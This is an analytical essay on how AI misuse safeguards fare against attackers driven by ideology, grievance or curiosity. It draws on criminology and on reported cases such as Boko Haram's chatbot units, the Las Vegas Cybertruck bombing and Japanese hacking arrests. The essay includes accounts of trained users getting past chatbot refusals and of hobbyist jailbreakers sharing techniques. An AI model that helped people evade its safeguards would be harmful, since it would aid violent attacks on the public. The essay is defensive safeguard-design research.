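# Designing AI misuse safeguards for attackers who are insensitive to cost

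## What makes an attacker insensitive to cost?

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer or provider uses to try to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as through fraud, a cyberattack, a shooting or a biological weapon. Many safeguards make harm slower, more expensive or riskier to cause, but still possible. These safeguards work well against people who weigh the trouble against a profit. They may work much less well against cost-insensitive attackers, whose decision to attack changes little when the attack becomes slower, more expensive or riskier for them. The usual examples are people who act from grievance, ideology or curiosity, though they are insensitive to cost in different ways.

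### The main safeguards

In refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to distinguish a user who asks about violence in the news or in fiction from one whose conversation is moving towards a threat. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that screen what the user types and what the model writes, and block harmful text. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks get past them.

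Monitoring means looking for signs of malice in how people use a model, sometimes with human reviewers reading what software has flagged. An account ban shuts a user out, and OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Identity checks make users show who they are before they get access. Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. A referral is a provider's report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports from the company to the US child-protection tip line in the first half of 2026.

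Under restricted release, a developer gives a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

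### When is an attack worth it?

The standard economic account of a criminal's choice comes from Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. (Utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to someone.) He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

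EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the offender's income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment converted into money. Raise p or f and the offence becomes less attractive. Becker did not assume that offenders know everything or calculate at lightning speed. He also counted psychic income in Y along with money, so the satisfaction of revenge has a place in the formula.

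For AI misuse, it helps to count the effort before the act as a cost, along with the punishment after it. A person attacks when they have the means and expect the value of the attack to exceed its total cost.

Fraudsters are the easy case because their gain is limited to what their victims can pay. *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (Reuters, 2026) describes accounts that OpenAI had banned, including those of romance scammers and people posing as law firms. In an invented example, a scam brings in $5,000 a month and costs the scammer $3,000 in time, accounts and expected punishment. A safeguard that adds $2,500 to the cost turns a $2,000 profit into a $500 loss. The scammer is then better off doing something else, even though the scam is still possible.

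An attacker who expects to die in the attack does not expect to face the punishment f, so U(Y − f) hardly differs from U(Y), and the whole expression is roughly U(Y) whatever the value of p. The extra $2,500 also matters less, since a person with no plans beyond next week has little reason to save money. The chance of being stopped beforehand still matters, and so does the effort, which they have to put in while alive.

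That effort may still matter. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that suicides in Britain fell substantially after non-toxic natural gas replaced toxic coal gas in homes, although many other methods remained. Criminologists disagree about how far obstacles similarly reduce violence driven by anger or belief.

### Three conditions under one name

The phrase "insensitive to cost" conflates three conditions. Let V be the value a person expects from the attack, C the cost they expect, and w the weight they give that cost when they decide. A person with the means attacks if V > wC. For a fraudster, V is modest and w is about 1.

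An attacker driven by ideology or a deep grievance can place an enormous value, V, on the attack. Their willingness to pay, meaning the most time, money or risk they would accept to carry it out, is then very high. They may weigh costs as carefully as a fraudster does and still go ahead. Raising the cost, C, would stop them in principle, but perhaps only at a level that would drive away legitimate users first. They probably still consider cost when choosing between methods, since they have reason to pick the least costly one, so a safeguard can change how they attack even if it doesn't stop them.

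Anger and impulse affect w. The person may have an ordinary willingness to pay, and tomorrow would think about prison, but is not thinking about it now. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) discuss a "provoked offender", who has no readiness to offend until pressure or provocation in the immediate setting supplies it. They were replying to Wortley, who had argued that this happens before the person weighs any costs and benefits.

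Cornish and Clarke accept that this happens but doubt that it is common. They think a single provocation makes someone ready to offend only if it is extreme, and that milder ones must be repeated over a long period. Even a provoked offender, once ready, then considers effort and risk as other offenders do. If they are right, a w close to zero usually doesn't last long, so it fits a blow in a quarrel better than an attack that takes weeks to prepare with a chatbot.

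Some people enjoy the obstacle, so for them V rises along with C. Wortley suggested that conspicuous barriers such as locks, bolts and anti-robbery screens may challenge a committed offender to try harder. A well-defended model could attract curious people for the same reason, and up to a point each new defence makes it a more interesting puzzle.

Becker's model allows for something close to this, a taste for danger. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000 both carry an expected loss of $1,000, yet people with experience of the courts commonly hold that a more likely penalty deters more than a heavier one. Becker showed that, within his model, this holds only if offenders prefer risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. That is some evidence that ordinary offenders like risk, but not that they like hard work, and a safeguard can be very tedious to get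 past while posing little danger to the attacker.

### Willingness and ability

A man with a grievance might be ready to spend everything he has on an attack, but have only $2,000 and no scientific training. His willingness to pay is very high, but his ability to pay is low. Deterrence means making a person decide against an act they could carry out, so it has to overcome his willingness. Denial means making a person unable to carry out the act, whatever they decide, so it only has to exceed his ability, which may be far more limited.

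Denial is rare in ordinary crime prevention. According to *Situational measures and mechanisms*, few measures make a crime impossible, and most shift the balance of effort, risk and reward at the margin. Ekblom and Tilley, whose work the chapter summarises, treat removing resources as a separate mechanism because it changes what offenders can do rather than what they choose to do. Their examples are locking up ladders that a burglar could use and clearing bottles from the street before a crowd can throw them.

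Anderljung and Hazell draw a similar distinction for AI in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They divide misuse into stages: a person gains access to a dangerous capability, uses it to do harm, and faces the consequences. Restrictions on capability act at the first stage, and punishment comes at the last, where it is supposed to deter further attempts.

Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act late where possible, because early restrictions also hinder legitimate users. They think early restrictions are most justified when the harm is especially severe, when later measures do little on their own, or when a developer can target the restriction narrowly. Later measures clearly do little against an attacker who does not care about consequences.

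The same safeguard can deter one person and block another. Suppose getting prohibited help from a model takes 100 hours of expert work. A skilled fraudster could do this but wouldn't, because it isn't profitable. An unskilled ideologue would willingly spend 1,000 hours on it but fail for lack of expertise. A skilled ideologue would put in the 100 hours and get the help.

Bengio and colleagues describe a real example of this split for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Hosting sites can take a dangerous model down, which significantly hinders many casual misusers. Motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or reposted.

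### Instrumental and expressive offences

In 1967, the criminologist William Chambliss drew a related distinction between instrumental offences, which people commit to gain something, and expressive offences, which they commit for what the act itself expresses or how it feels. Most property crime is instrumental, while "crimes of passion" are a standard example of expressive crime. He also sorted offenders by whether they had a high or low commitment to crime as a way of life. He concluded that punishment was more likely to deter instrumental offences than expressive ones at either level of commitment.

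Thomas and Williams, in *Deterrence of Crime*, kept the distinction and changed what commitment meant. For them it is a person's attachment to the particular act: how strongly they feel about it, how far they prefer it to the alternatives, and how much it belongs to their idea of who they are. Most murderers have no criminal career, so Chambliss had counted them as weakly committed. Thomas and Williams counted many of them as highly committed, because in some circumstances violence ranks above anything else such a person might do. Their ordering runs, from hardest to easiest to deter:

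- expressive acts with high commitment
- instrumental acts with high commitment
- expressive acts with low commitment
- instrumental acts with low commitment

Commitment matters more than expressiveness in this ordering, which affects how ideological attackers should be classified. Someone who plans a bombing to change a government's policy is using violence as a means, so the act is instrumental by Chambliss's definition. It would be a mistake to group such attackers with fraudsters for that reason.

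The evidence behind the ordering is thin. Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment. They ranked six serious crimes by expressiveness, from homicide down to robbery and burglary, using the opinions of 100 undergraduates, some faculty colleagues and the earlier literature. They compared this ranking with four earlier studies of how strongly a higher likelihood of prison was associated with lower crime rates. In three comparisons, the more expressive crimes looked harder to deter, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.76. The fourth showed almost no relationship (−0.04). With only six data points in each comparison, and five in one, these results justify taking the idea seriously but little more. Homicide and burglary also differ in many ways besides expressiveness.

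### Five levers

Situational crime prevention tries to prevent crime by changing the immediate setting of the act instead of the offender's character. Cornish and Clarke group its 25 techniques under five general strategies, or levers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) applies the scheme to cybercrime in its teaching module *Situational crime prevention*, and warns that the techniques overlap and do not all suit every crime. The scheme also fits AI misuse fairly well. The warnings in the last row of the table below are among the enforcement actions that OpenAI lists in *Transparency and content moderation*.

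| Lever | Example from ordinary crime | Example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase the effort | Steering-column locks | Refusal training, which makes a user look for another route to the answer |
| Increase the risk | Burglar alarms | Monitoring that can end in a referral to the police |
| Reduce the reward | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user who gets past the refusals gains less (Bengio and colleagues discuss the method) |
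| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | Pointing a troubled user to real-world support, as OpenAI does |
| Remove excuses | Signs reading "Shoplifting is stealing" | Warning a user about a violation and its possible consequences |

Cornish and Clarke match different ways of preventing crime to different types of offender. Raising the effort and risk and lowering the reward are for the predatory offender, who has already decided to offend, has few scruples and wants the most for the least trouble. Removing excuses is for the "mundane" offender, a mostly law-abiding person who cheats on expenses or drives home drunk and would rather not think of it as crime. Reducing provocations is for the provoked offender.

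The ideological attacker fits none of these well. They are as ready to act as the predator but may not mind the trouble, and a warning that appeals to conscience is unlikely to deter someone whose conscience approves of the attack.

Real people do not fit neatly into these types, and Cornish and Clarke concede that the types are crude. Thomas and Williams similarly acknowledge that professional criminals commit crimes for money but also see crime as central to who they are. A person with a grievance may also want attention, enjoy outwitting a safeguard and hope to make money, and the mix of motives can change from week to week. The provider sees very little of these motives. The same question about a toxin could come from a curious student, an extortionist or someone who plans to die, and the provider usually has to choose its response without knowing which.

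## Who has misused AI without seeking profit?

A provider usually learns a user's motive late, if at all, from a manifesto, a police statement or the news. Enough cases are now public to compare what ideologues, people with grievances and curious people wanted from a chatbot, what they got, and whether it made much difference to what they did.

The widest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a group that tracks how terrorists use the internet. Its director, Adam Hadley, reports in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that the group has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. According to the group's announcement, shared by the German crime-prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), the count covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent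 extremism, so it can include attackers who have no ideology.

The 70 are people who died in attacks where someone had used AI. Nobody has worked out how many of them would have lived if the attackers had not used it. The count also doesn't show the trend. In November, the Czech site Novinky.cz gave the same rounded figures that Hadley had given in July. Its story, *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026), was about a British hearing on the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada.

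### Ideology

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked at a narrower group in *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (October 2026), which covers terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that were prepared partly with generative AI. It leaves out propaganda, which is probably the most common extremist use of AI but is little evidence about attacks by itself.

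ICCT counts at least eleven plots since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analysed twelve plots, all of them supported by chatbots. The two figures are consistent because eleven is a minimum, but any finding about the analysed plots has twelve as its denominator.

Known AI use looks uncommon among terrorist plots. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that ten EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or ended in the attackers' arrest or another intervention. Police in 21 countries arrested 486 suspects. ICCT's twelve plots are few by comparison, even though they come from a larger area and a longer period. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that security agencies often don't disclose what a suspect did with a chatbot, so the true share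 of plots involving AI could be a good deal higher.

ICCT's opening example shows how little the public may know about a suspect's use of AI. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning" but did not release details. Researchers can include a plot in a list based on such an allegation, but they need more information to judge whether the chatbot helped.

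ICCT also chose its plots because AI was involved, so its collection shows what plotters use chatbots for but not whether chatbots help them get further. Testing that would require a comparison group of similar people who planned attacks without AI.

On what they use chatbots for, Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025. It divides the help into three kinds:

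- learning, on subjects from avoiding detection to explosives
- visualising, such as making images of the planned attack
- refining tactics in a back-and-forth conversation fitted to the plotter's own situation

Safeguards can easily recognise only some of this misuse. A question about explosives is suspicious in itself, but a picture of a burning building could be for a film poster, and advice on a timetable or route may look harmless unless the provider can see the rest of the plan.

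A chatbot may also take the place of a human contact. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that members of terrorist groups in conflict zones used to contact sympathisers over social media and urge them to attack. Some lone attackers now go to ChatGPT for that support instead, although Dass does not think that AI has replaced the human planners.

The Red Fort explosion, which killed people in New Delhi in November 2025, falls outside ICCT's regions. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. This finding doesn't establish whether the cell used ChatGPT's answers to build the bomb, and a cell with several members presumably had other sources too.

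### Boko Haram's AI units

Much more detail is available about Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge reports interviewing 27 former members of its two main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). She held 57 interviews in all, in summer 2025 and early 2026.

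HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports what they told her. The factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked how to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, make explosives more powerful and plan attacks. After attacks, they asked what had gone wrong. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

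Both factions set up special units of five to 20 people each to query chatbots, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent their questions to a commander or the unit and waited for an answer. The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members said the refusals were manageable and trained users could get past them.

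The evasion cost is the time or money a user must spend to get prohibited help from a safeguarded model. A lone attacker has to bear all of it, but a group can spread it across its members. Boko Haram could train a few people once and have them answer questions for hundreds of fighters, so the evasion cost per question was probably low even if the training was slow and expensive. Loose networks also share costs, to a lesser extent. According to DW, two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, wrote in a June 2026 analysis that they had seen extremists split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These extremists were evidently short of money, however strongly they believed in their cause.

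The former members thought the help mattered, and described stronger bombs and better-coordinated attacks. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. They might have learned this from the 60 deaths alone. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

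ASIS International quotes the study as finding that several improvements together enabled complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, which no single improvement would have allowed. This compares many improvements with one, so it leaves open whether the group could have made the same improvements with manuals, videos and foreign trainers, as armed groups did before chatbots.

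ISWAP wanted to jump motorcycles over the defensive trenches around fortified bases, and used AI to work out how to copy jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* adds that they then took the base.

Losing a few hours to refusals will not deter a group that accepts 18 deaths during practice. Yet it wanted AI's help to lose fewer fighters, and ASIS International reports that the group also built bombs for that purpose. So it did weigh its losses, as an ideological attacker may do even when it will accept very large ones. The motorcycle question also shows a limit of refusals unrelated to evasion, because nobody would want a chatbot to refuse all questions about jumping a motorcycle.

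The interviews are weaker evidence than chat logs would be. They rely on memory, often of events a year or more earlier, and people who have left an armed group may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they did. Still, the study comes much closer to the users than most research on this subject, and Juelich spoke to many of the 27 people more than once, for a total of 57 interviews. Most of the AI use dates from 2024. AI companies say that their safeguards have improved significantly since then, but the study did not test the newer ones.

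The group's use of AI also remained conventional. The Decoder reports that some former members told Juelich the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. This is a reason for concern about what the group might ask a chatbot for later, but it is not evidence that a chatbot has brought the group any closer to having such weapons.

### Grievance and mixed motives

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. The blast injured seven bystanders. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that he had asked ChatGPT his questions on December 27, the day before he rented the truck.

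CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that the bomber asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where he could buy fireworks, and how to buy a phone without giving his identity. He asked at least 17 questions within an hour. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*, the questions police showed to the press were in plain English and contained no jailbreak attempt.

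OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger already public information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. According to the same techyes report, officials described the blast as a fairly slow burn, which does less damage than a high-explosive detonation. Livelsberger was also a trained soldier with years of experience. ChatGPT probably saved him some searching, but it doesn't seem to have done much more.

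His motives combined protest, grief, fear and suicidal intent, so any single category would leave something out. In notes that police released, he called the explosion a wake-up call for the country and wrote of comrades he had lost. Investigators say he believed someone was following him. His writings indicate that he did not intend to kill anyone else (Carrier Management, 2025).

For a safeguard designer, it matters more that he expected to die, so the threat of punishment could not deter him. He also had no criminal history that might have alerted the police. He spent an hour asking and had five days left, so a safeguard that made him spend an afternoon instead would probably have changed little. To keep the information from him altogether, a safeguard would have had to cover web search and fireworks shops too.

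Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 and died in the explosion. He believed it was wrong to bring people into the world, which makes the clinic an ideological target, but his writings and recordings also dwelt on his wish to die. According to My Privacy Blog's *The Dark Side of Conversational AI*, federal authorities say records from an AI chat program show that he researched how to make powerful explosions.

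Prosecutors also accused a second man, Daniel Park, of supplying Bartkus with a large quantity of a chemical for the bomb. Whatever Bartkus learned from the chatbot, he could not have built the bomb without materials. Controls on who may buy them apply regardless of where the buyer got the instructions.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that he wrote his manifesto with the help of ChatGPT, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that he also used it in planning. He wrote in the manifesto that he chose girls because they were easier targets and because he liked the idea of hurting them. Cook reports that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting" and gave no political motive.

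ChatGPT probably contributed little to the stabbing itself, since a knife attack doesn't take much technical knowledge. It may have contributed more to the manifesto, which is part of the attack for an attacker who wants an audience. The boy allegedly also recorded the stabbing on Snapchat and asked people online to save the video and give it to him after his release.

That request suggests that he expected to be caught and locked up, and went ahead anyway. He was not acting in a blind rage. If he picked girls partly because they were easier to hurt, then effort still mattered to him, even though the prospect of prison did not stop him. By his own account, the excitement was a large part of the reward.

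EU officials classify such attacks as nihilistic violent extremism, which is violence committed largely for its own sake or for status in an online community. Europol, the EU police agency, keeps no statistics on it because definitions differ and some of the acts are ordinary crimes. This makes the counts hard to compare. For example, a boy who wanted excitement may be missing from a list of terrorist plots but is included in a list of mass violence.

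People without a profit motive may still worry about legal consequences. DW reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in California had ChatGPT make images of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette. If the suspicion is right, he set a fire for no obvious gain but still thought about who would be blamed.

### Curiosity

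People who misuse AI out of curiosity mostly target the model rather than other people. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of people from many backgrounds who try to make language models produce things they are not supposed to produce. Curiosity and fun motivated most of them, along with some concern about the harm the models could do.

The study defines this activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious. These people usually stop once they get the forbidden output, and they may never use it even if it is dangerous. Because the definition excludes malice, we can't use the interviews to estimate what proportion of all the people who attack models are harmless.

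The study does support the worry that a safeguard's difficulty can attract some people. It also describes the activity as a team effort, in which people learn from each other's attempts. A hobbyist who means no harm may therefore still cause it by finding and publishing a technique that someone with a grievance could not have worked out alone.

Two Japanese police cases involve real victims, but the motives in both are mixed. In February 2025, police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16, whom they suspected of using other people's login details to take out phone lines with the company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had used ChatGPT to help with the program that did this. They allegedly sold the lines for cryptocurrency worth about 7.5 million yen (roughly $50,000). If so, they were at least partly seeking profit, and a safeguard that made the scheme less profitable might have deterred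 them.

The other case is a better example of curiosity. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old boy from Osaka on suspicion of hacking Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, in an attack that exposed the data of some seven million customers. He had allegedly used ChatGPT to help write his attack program. Japanese press reports quoted him as saying that he enjoyed finding weaknesses in systems. But police had already arrested him on suspicion of buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card, so he was apparently also willing to use his skills for money. He could program before he used ChatGPT, which suggests that it sped up his work but may not have given him abilities he lacked.

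### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Nearly all of these people are known because they attacked, died or came to police attention. Hadley, in CTC Sentinel, calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator because they reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. They are therefore better evidence about the chatbots and safeguards of 2024 and 2025 than about those of late 2026.

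Lists of known attackers leave out the people whom safeguards stopped. In a hypothetical example, 100 people ask a chatbot for help with an attack. It refuses, and 80 of them give up. The other 20 carry on, police catch ten, and five of the court files mention the chatbot. A researcher who collects those five files will see the safeguard fail every time, even though it stopped 80% of those who asked. If it had stopped only 10%, there would be more files, but they would look much the same. A list of attackers is therefore poor evidence that refusals don't work, even on angry or ideological people.

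Some successes are also missing from published counts. A plotter who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with a provider, and police who have a confession and a weapon may never search the chat history. The true number of cases is almost certainly larger than any of these counts, by an unknown amount.

The opposite error is to assume that a chatbot helped cause an attack whenever the attacker used one. Many people, including attackers, now ask chatbots ordinary questions. A bomber who asks for a route, for example, could have used a paper map. To be useful, a case report would have to show that the attacker acted on the chatbot's answer and could not easily have found it elsewhere. None of the lone-attacker cases above clearly meets that standard.

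Web search is the usual alternative to AI. Dass and others point out in DW that a would-be attacker can find bomb-making instructions online, and Dass doubts that AI alone will make attacks more successful. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he argues that chatbots give faster, easier and more complete access to it, and so take people with little time or ability much further. His group found that 15 of the 27 models it tested gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time.

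Both can be right because they concern different attackers. Livelsberger could probably have found his answers in an evening. A teenager without scientific training may not know what to search for or which of two contradictory pages to believe, so a patient explanation could help them far more than another document. Around a third of the people arrested over terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Such explanations should matter more for weapons that are harder to make, but the known lone attackers mostly chose easy ones.

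Hadley also thinks it is a mistake to look for a single decisive answer from the chatbot. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help someone justify a target or overcome a hesitation, and these small effects add up over a long conversation. Emily Klein of Moonshot similarly told DW that a chatbot can validate a grievance long before anyone plans an attack, though she added that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. Cases like Pirkkala are compatible with her argument, but testing it would require the whole conversation and some idea of what the person would have done without it.

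## Do obstacles stop people driven by anger, belief or excitement?

Research outside AI offers better evidence about obstacles than a list of known attackers, which leaves out people who gave up. Researchers can count suicides across a country, or at a single bridge, before and after someone made suicide harder, and the people who gave up lower the count. These figures bear on an older argument among criminologists about whether obstacles should work at all on people who aren't after money.

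### Hayward's doubts

In *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, Keith Hayward (2007) accepted that situational measures had cut shoplifting and theft from vehicles, and were often the most practical and cost-effective response to everyday crime. He doubted they would do as much against expressive crime, such as gang crime, rape, drunken assault, fire-setting and hoax calls to the emergency services.

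Hayward cites the criminologist Exum's study of how alcohol and anger affect decisions about violence. Exum suggested that the rational choice model, in which offenders weigh costs against benefits, might explain only "cool-headed" behaviour and fail when people are emotionally charged. Hayward also cites legal scholars who think that many young offenders live so much in the present that only immediate and certain punishment strongly deters them. Such people give cost a low weight, the w in V > wC, so raising C has little effect on their decisions.

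Hayward also argues that consumer culture teaches people to want new sensations immediately, and that breaking the law is one way to get them. For people seeking excitement, an obstacle may add to the attraction. He reports that joyriders often see speed cameras as a challenge, and that graffiti artists, skateboarders and train surfers admit they are attracted by the signs meant to keep them away.

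This is plausible, but Hayward doesn't say how common it is. That matters because a sign succeeds only if it puts off more graffiti artists than it attracts. He supports his argument with examples but doesn't test any particular measure.

### Farrell's reply

Graham Farrell's *Situational Crime Prevention and Its Discontents* (2010) is a reply to Hayward that borrows his title. Farrell read Hayward as claiming that situational prevention cannot tackle crimes of anger, hostility and excitement because the rational choice perspective cannot account for the intangible side of an offender's decisions. Farrell disagreed on both points, arguing that situational prevention applies to expressive and irrational crimes in many ways and that such crimes fit readily into a choice framework.

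Pub fights are a good test of whether obstacles stop angry people. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) note that violence is more likely in large pubs full of young men who don't know each other, where people can't avoid jostling and the bar staff have little training. They describe a drunk man who comes back from the toilet to find someone in his chair. He asks for it back rudely, gets a rude answer, and fights because he doesn't want to look weak in front of the others. He gains nothing material, yet a manager can make the fight less likely without changing anyone's temper, by providing more space and better staff.

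Felson and Clarke give another example from the United States, where caller identification removed much of the opportunity for obscene and threatening phone calls by taking away the anonymity callers needed. Most of those callers presumably weren't after money either.

So Farrell is right that situational measures can work against expressive crime, but he was answering a stronger claim than Hayward had made. Hayward had called the measures "limited" against such crime and said they might be "a less effective tool", which is consistent with the pub and telephone examples. In *A response to Farrell* (2012), Hayward said that he did not intend an outright critique of situational prevention, but he rejected Farrell's view that cultural criminology, Hayward's own approach, had little to offer crime reduction.

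Farrell is also right that a choice model can include intangible rewards, but this point matters less, because Becker's formula already counted psychic income and Hayward pointed out that a bank robber earns status as well as cash. Hayward wanted a broader idea of rationality that includes emotion.

A model that allows for every motive can explain any act after it has happened. If a fence stops a teenager, we can say the thrill wasn't worth the trouble, and if the teenager climbs it, we can say it was. To predict which will happen, a designer has to find out what the teenager gets from climbing. This is Hayward's strongest point, and Farrell's broader definition of a reward doesn't answer it.

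### What sets a person off

Hayward and Farrell mostly argued about how people weigh an act they are already considering. Richard Wortley asked what leads them to consider it. Cornish and Clarke summarise his answer as four "precipitators", features of a setting that can give someone a motive they did not bring with them. The last column of this table adds a possible counterpart in a chatbot, but only by analogy, since Wortley was writing about places such as prisons and bars.

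| Precipitator | How it works | Ordinary example | Possible chatbot counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | A cue brings the act to mind or makes it look feasible | An open window | A harmful idea that the user had not asked for |
| Pressures | Other people push someone towards the act | A boss who tells an employee to falsify the accounts | Repeated encouragement of an angry user |
| Permissions | The setting makes the act seem excusable | A workplace where "everyone's on the take" | A justification for the user's choice of victim |
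| Provocations | Stress or frustration produces an aggressive reaction | Crowding, noise or a service that keeps failing | An insulting or baffling refusal |

Precipitators affect people before they weigh the pros and cons of offending, so removing one can prevent an offence before they meet any obstacle. Wortley also thought this approach was usually "softer" than blocking an opportunity. People are less likely to notice it, so they are less likely to resent it or look for another target.

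Cornish and Clarke accepted much of this but gave it less room than Wortley wanted. He had proposed a table of 16 techniques alongside the 16 in Clarke's 1997 list, and they combined the two approaches in a single list of 25. They argued that prompts mostly make an offender aware of an opportunity, so the usual measures to increase effort and risk and reduce rewards already deal with them. Clarke's list also already covered permissions, under "removing excuses", so the main addition was pressures and provocations.

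They had doubts about provocation because people take the same event so differently. A therapist, for example, takes an aggressive remark differently from a gang member with a reputation to defend. They expected trouble from provocations that are extreme or repeated, that threaten something central to how a person lives, that the person cannot get away from, or that push someone already close to acting into doing so. Prisons often combine several of these. They also thought the soft measures may sometimes backfire. A sign announcing that shoplifting is stealing may give someone the idea of shoplifting, and petty rules may annoy even law-abiding people.

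Their three types of offender also differ in how settled the decision to offend is. The predator has a standing intention to offend, while the provoked offender decides only when provoked. The mundane offender is only ever provisionally ready, and may still drop the idea at the scene if something there pricks their conscience.

If this is right, obstacles should work better on someone who has only recently decided, or has not fully decided, than on an ideologue who decided weeks ago and has been preparing since. Cornish and Clarke propose this as theory but do not test it in their chapter. The natural experiments below come closer to testing it, although most of them concern suicide.

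### The change in Britain's gas supply

Obstacles appear to prevent some suicides, even though the motive is usually strong, punishment is irrelevant, and a country cannot remove every means. When Britain made its domestic gas less poisonous, for reasons unrelated to suicide, the number of suicides fell by about a third.

In the late 1950s, most British homes used gas made from coal, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s, suppliers began making less toxic gas from oil. They then replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Felson and Clarke reproduce annual figures for England and Wales from a 1988 study by Clarke and Pat Mayhew. The last column here is the total minus the gas deaths.

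| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |

Between 1963 and 1975, the annual number of gas suicides fell by 2,345, while the number by other methods rose by 324. Even if all 324 of those people would have used gas had it still been poisonous, other methods replaced only about one in seven of the gas deaths.

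The true share could be lower. Suicides by other methods rose by 685 between 1958 and 1963, while gas suicides fell by only 269, so something else was pushing them up. The share could be higher if suicides by other methods would have fallen had the gas stayed the same. That seems less likely, since Felson and Clarke report that suicide was generally rising elsewhere in Europe at the time.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell markedly between 1960 and 1971 in every age group and in both sexes, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales. The timing of the fall matched the drop in the gas's carbon monoxide content, which is further evidence that the change in the gas caused it. A change in the economy or in medical care would probably have affected some groups much more than others.

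A 1973 article in New Society drew a different conclusion, pointing to an increase in attempted suicide by self-poisoning. On this view, many people had switched to a method that doctors could treat more easily. The article also mentioned the work of the Samaritans, a helpline charity, and disagreements among professionals over how to classify deaths. If people did switch, the change in the gas prevented fewer attempts than the death figures suggest, but it still saved the lives of those who survived the other method.

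The results are less clear in Scotland and the Netherlands, where total suicides seemed to fall less after the gas changed. Clarke and Mayhew concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicides by other methods happened to be rising at the same time, which hid the benefit. They may be right, but the annual totals would look much the same if people had switched methods. The English and Welsh figures are stronger evidence because the total fell so far.

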